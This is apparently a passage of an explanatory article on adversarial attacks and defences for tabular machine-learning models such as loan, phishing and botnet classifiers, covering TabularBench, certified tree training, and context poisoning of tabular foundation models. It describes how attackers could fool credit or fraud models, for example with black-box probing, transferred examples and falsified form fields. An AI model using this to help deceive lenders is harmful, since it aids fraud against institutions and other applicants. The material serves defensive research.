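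A model can also fail in the opposite direction and still score well. The benchmark attacks only one class, so a model that assigns almost every record to that class is very hard to fool. After adversarial training, TabNet predicted death for 98.4 percent of the hospital patients who died, but classified only 10.4 percent of all patients correctly. Its score of 58.4 percent under attack therefore doesn't show that the model is useful.

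The best results on phishing show this problem in a milder form. The reported accuracy and recall imply that TabNet flagged about 5 percent of legitimate addresses before adversarial training and 59 percent afterwards. For STG, the share rose from 9 to 22 percent. The other three models flagged at most 9 percent after training, so their smaller gains are more useful. TabTransformer's improvement on loans also appears genuine, since its overall accuracy fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 percent.

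### Synthetic data and larger budgets

Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding synthetic records to the training data. They used five generators, neural networks that learn to imitate a table, and produced 100 synthetic records for every real one. A sixth method, CutMix, combines half the columns of one real record with the remaining columns of another record in the same class. This can break relations between columns, for example by pairing one loan's term with another's instalment.

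The benefit of adding data augmentation to adversarial training depended on the dataset and the model. On loans, adversarial training alone left VIME with 10.4 percent accuracy under CAA. Adding records from the TVAE generator raised this to 66.1 percent, while overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 65.1 to 62.8 percent. For RLN, records from the GOGGLE generator cut accuracy under attack from 63.0 to 32.0 percent. On phishing addresses, the CTGAN generator raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 56.7 to 66.0 percent, while CutMix lowered it to 40.3 percent. CutMix was still the best method in seven of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture.

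When trained with synthetic records from CTGAN or TVAE, VIME labelled almost all network traffic as botnet traffic, which gave it a perfect score under attack but an overall accuracy of 0.7 percent. The team looked for the cause of similar collapses on the loan data but found no clear defect in the synthetic records. A classifier could not distinguish the output of a generator that caused collapses from that of one that did not.

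Simonetto and colleagues also found that clean and robust accuracy were more strongly correlated after adversarial training, with the correlation on loans rising from 0.15 to 0.76. But both measures cover only the attacked class, so a model that flags nearly everything scores high on both, and one that flags almost nothing scores low on both. Such collapsed models may account for some of the correlation.

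The standard attack has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and runs for 10 gradient steps and 100 generations of search. Other tests raised the budget to as much as 5, the gradient steps to 100 and the generations to 1,000. On phishing addresses, the best models trained with both adversarial examples and synthetic data withstood the longer searches. At a budget of 5, TabNet's accuracy stayed above 40 percent with synthetic data but fell to zero with adversarial training alone. A defender who expects larger changes than those used in training therefore cannot rely on the result at the standard budget.

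### Checks before and after the model

TabularBench tests only adversarial training and data augmentation because, according to Simonetto and colleagues, other defences fail once attackers adapt to them. But the systems around a model often have further checks, which can still make an attack harder.

One defence is to reject records that break validity rules. This stops attackers who do not know the rules, as the results for TabTransformer on loans show, and does not affect honest applicants if the rules are correct. CAA is an adaptive attack on this defence because it includes the rules in its search. Other attackers could learn about the rules from rejections. If the system rejects a 60-month loan with the old instalment but accepts it with a lower one, the attacker has learnt that the two columns are related. Limiting the number of attempts and not explaining rejections would slow this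 down. No such check can detect a false income that is consistent with the rest of the form.

An attacker who has only the application form cannot calculate the gradient for the complete row if the bank adds hidden columns, such as payment history or ratios it calculates. An adaptive attacker can still treat the system as a black box, submitting different forms and keeping the changes that raise the score, which already includes the effect of the hidden columns. If the system returns only a decision, the attacker needs more attempts, and a lender would probably notice hundreds of applications from one person. An attacker with a stolen or imitated model would need fewer attempts, although an imitation without the hidden columns might be inaccurate.

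Outlier detection flags unusual records that obey the rules, and might catch simple attacks like those with high outlier rates in *TabAttackBench*. An adaptive attacker can add the detector's score to the attack's objective or search only for records near the genuine data, as the on-manifold attacks do. False alarms also limit how strict the detector can be. The botnet dataset has about 198,000 records, of which roughly 1,400 are botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged 1 percent of the legitimate records would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms.

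### Telling reviewers what to verify

A lender can also ask for proof of the facts that determined its decision. *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for choosing those facts. Its example is a customer who lies about age or salary to get credit insurance. An expert can check whether such answers are true.

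The method looks for the columns that could most easily have changed the decision. It starts from the submitted record and draws many random records that the model classifies differently. On the straight line between the submitted record and each of these, it finds the point where the decision changes. It then generates more records around these points, labels them with the model, and trains a small decision tree to imitate the model in that region. The columns that most influence this tree's output are the ones to verify. The method needs only the model's decisions, so it works with any classifier.

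Renard and colleagues tested the method on German Credit data with a random forest of 200 trees. In their one worked example, changing an applicant's age from 47 to 46 turned a rejection into an approval. The method assigned an importance of 0.43 to the amount of credit, 0.28 to credit history and 0.10 to age. Age ranked third, but they argue that it was the highest-ranked feature a customer could easily falsify. Checking an identity document would then reveal the false age.

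This approach can catch a plausible lie, which the other checks would miss. However, Renard and colleagues present it as work in progress and did not test it with attack algorithms or human reviewers. An adaptive attacker would avoid columns that are easy to verify or spread the lie over several less important ones. The attacker can also influence which columns are listed, because the method calculates the list from the altered record. A larger lie might move the record to a part of the data where other columns seem decisive. Checking every document would prevent this but would lose the advantage of a short list.

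### Decision trees

Many tabular systems use ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above €60,000, and outputs a score. A random forest averages the scores of many trees, while XGBoost adds up the scores of trees that are each trained to correct the errors of earlier ones. An ensemble's score stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to work out which changes to make.

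This does not make trees secure. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that CAPGD, the gradient part of CAA, cannot attack them, but the evolutionary search can:

| Model | Loans: clean → attacked | Phishing: clean → attacked | Hospital: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5% | 95.9 → 48.3% | 49.3 → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3% | 97.4 → 16.3% | 80.4 → 35.7% |

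Even these figures overstate the forest's robustness. Adversarial loans built against the neural network VIME lowered the random forest's accuracy to 6.5 percent, compared with 27.5 percent under direct attack. The same loans lowered XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2 percent, about as much as a direct attack did. An attacker can therefore use gradients against trees by attacking a neural network and transferring the resulting examples.

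Trees do have an advantage for defenders, because the effect of every change within a limit is comparatively easy to bound. Each final score, or leaf, applies to a box-shaped region of the data. If the attacker wants a high total score and may change every column by at most ε, that total cannot exceed

$$\sum_{m}\;\max_{\ell\,\in\,\mathcal{R}_m(x,\varepsilon)} v_\ell$$

where $\mathcal{R}_m(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of leaves in tree m that the attacker can reach and $v_\ell$ is the score of leaf ℓ. If this bound is still below the score needed for approval, no attack within the limit can succeed.

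Suppose a lender adds the outputs of two decision trees and approves applicants whose total is positive. One tree gives +0.6 if scaled income is above 0.30 and −0.4 otherwise. The other gives +0.3 if scaled time at the address is above 0.10 and −0.2 otherwise. The applicant from the earlier example has an income of 0.20 and a time at the address of 0.075, so her total is −0.6. If she can change each value by at most 0.05, she can cross the address threshold but not the income threshold. Her total is at most −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so no allowed change can get her approved. If she can change each value by 0.15, she can cross both thresholds and raise her total to 0.9.

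When several trees use the same column, the bound can be too pessimistic. One tree may give its highest score for an income below 0.22 and another for an income above 0.24, but no applicant can have both. The bound also covers records that break validity rules. In both cases, certificates remain correct, but the defender may fail to certify some safe decisions.

Certified training uses such bounds while building the trees. Ordinary training chooses thresholds that separate the classes in the original data, whereas certified training assumes that any record within ε of a threshold will land on the side worse for the defender. It therefore prefers thresholds in gaps between the classes, where few records are close enough to cross. A lender could also replace ε with limits on how much an attacker can change each column. The guarantee still depends on those limits. If it covers lies about income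 of up to €10,000, a €30,000 lie may still turn a rejection into an approval.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained on many synthetic tables so that it can be used on new tables without further training. The user supplies labelled records, called the context, along with the record to classify. The model compares the new record with the context and predicts its label. A bank could give such a model 10,000 past loans and use it to predict whether a new applicant will default.

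*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFNv2 and TabICL on loan, phishing and hospital data. The attacker knows the model and its context but can change only the record being classified. CAA lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy on the attacked class from 59.7 to 9.0 percent on loans, from 97.1 to 25.2 percent on phishing addresses and from 70.7 to 30.8 percent on hospital data. TabICL did similarly badly. Without adversarial training, STG kept 52.6 to 63.6 percent accuracy on the same three datasets.

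Keeping the context secret may help, but how much depends on the data. In the study, an attacker had another copy of TabPFNv2 and a random tenth of the target's context. The attacks left the target with 46.0 percent accuracy on loan data, compared with 9.2 percent when the attacker had the full context. On hospital data, the two accuracies were much closer, at 36.9 and 30.8 percent. Foundation models also make it easy to imitate someone else's system, because the attacker needs only a few labelled records and no training.

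The study compares two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model's weights, as in ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the weights alone and changes the context instead:

$$\min_{\delta^*}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(h(x+\delta \mid X_c+\delta^*,\,Y_c),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the records and labels in the context, h is the model, δ is the attacker's change to the new record and δ* is the defender's change to the context. The defender divides the context into five parts, attacks the records in one part while the model uses the other four as context, and puts the altered records back in the context with their correct labels. The defender repeats this part by part for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original record, so the changes don't accumulate.

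Both defences generated examples using CAA with a budget of 0.3. The table gives the models' accuracy under CAA attacks with a budget of 0.5.

| Model and defence | Loans | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, no defence | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, changed weights | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2, changed context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
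| TabICL, changed weights | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, changed context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Changing the context worked much better, possibly because these models rely more on the context than on their weights when they face a new task. It lowered overall accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. The study concludes that the best adversarially trained conventional models are still more robust. That is true on loans, where TabTransformer kept 69.9 percent in this study. But on phishing addresses, the models with the highest scores were TabNet and STG, which flag many legitimate addresses. TabICL with a changed context flagged only about 6 percent of legitimate addresses, so it may be the better choice in practice.

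When the defender changed TabPFNv2's context using only CAPGD, accuracy on phishing addresses was 94.7 percent under CAPGD but 25.9 percent under CAA, almost the same as without a defence. Defending with examples from a fast gradient attack can therefore leave a model vulnerable to a slower search, even when those examples obey the rules. The undefended models also did much worse on phishing addresses as the search grew from 50 to 200 generations, so a longer search might lower the defended models' results too.

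### Attacks on the labelled examples

The context is a second target for attackers who can tamper with it. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave approximately as if they were taking a weighted vote among the labelled records in the context, with more weight for records the model treats as similar to the new one. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages its internal representations of the records in each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest to the new record's representation.

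Biloš and colleagues used these findings to design changes to the context. One attack, hub poisoning, reverses the labels of the records that are closest on average to all the others, because these should influence many votes. Another, rank warping, replaces each value with its rank in the column. Incomes of €20,000, €21,000 and €200,000 become 1, 2 and 3, which preserves their order but hides the large gap. Across 24 datasets, the attacks changed average accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

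| Change to the context | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Rank warping | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |

Both attacks hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered records. Mitra resisted rank warping because it converts values to quantiles, which depend mainly on the order of the values. Several other attacks, such as adding columns of noise, hurt the ordinary network at least as much as the foundation models, so foundation models are not particularly vulnerable to them.

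These losses are much smaller than those from CAA, but the two are not directly comparable, because these are averages over unaltered new records, while CAA searches for the worst change to each record separately. The two attacks also require different access. A loan applicant can change an application but usually not the bank's file of past loans. Someone who contributes many labelled records, such as a partner company, may be able to influence the context.

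Adversarial in-context learning assumes that the original context is trustworthy, so it was not designed to stop an attacker who tampers with that context. Biloš and colleagues suggest giving less weight to records that influence many predictions and converting values to quantiles first, but leave testing both to future work.
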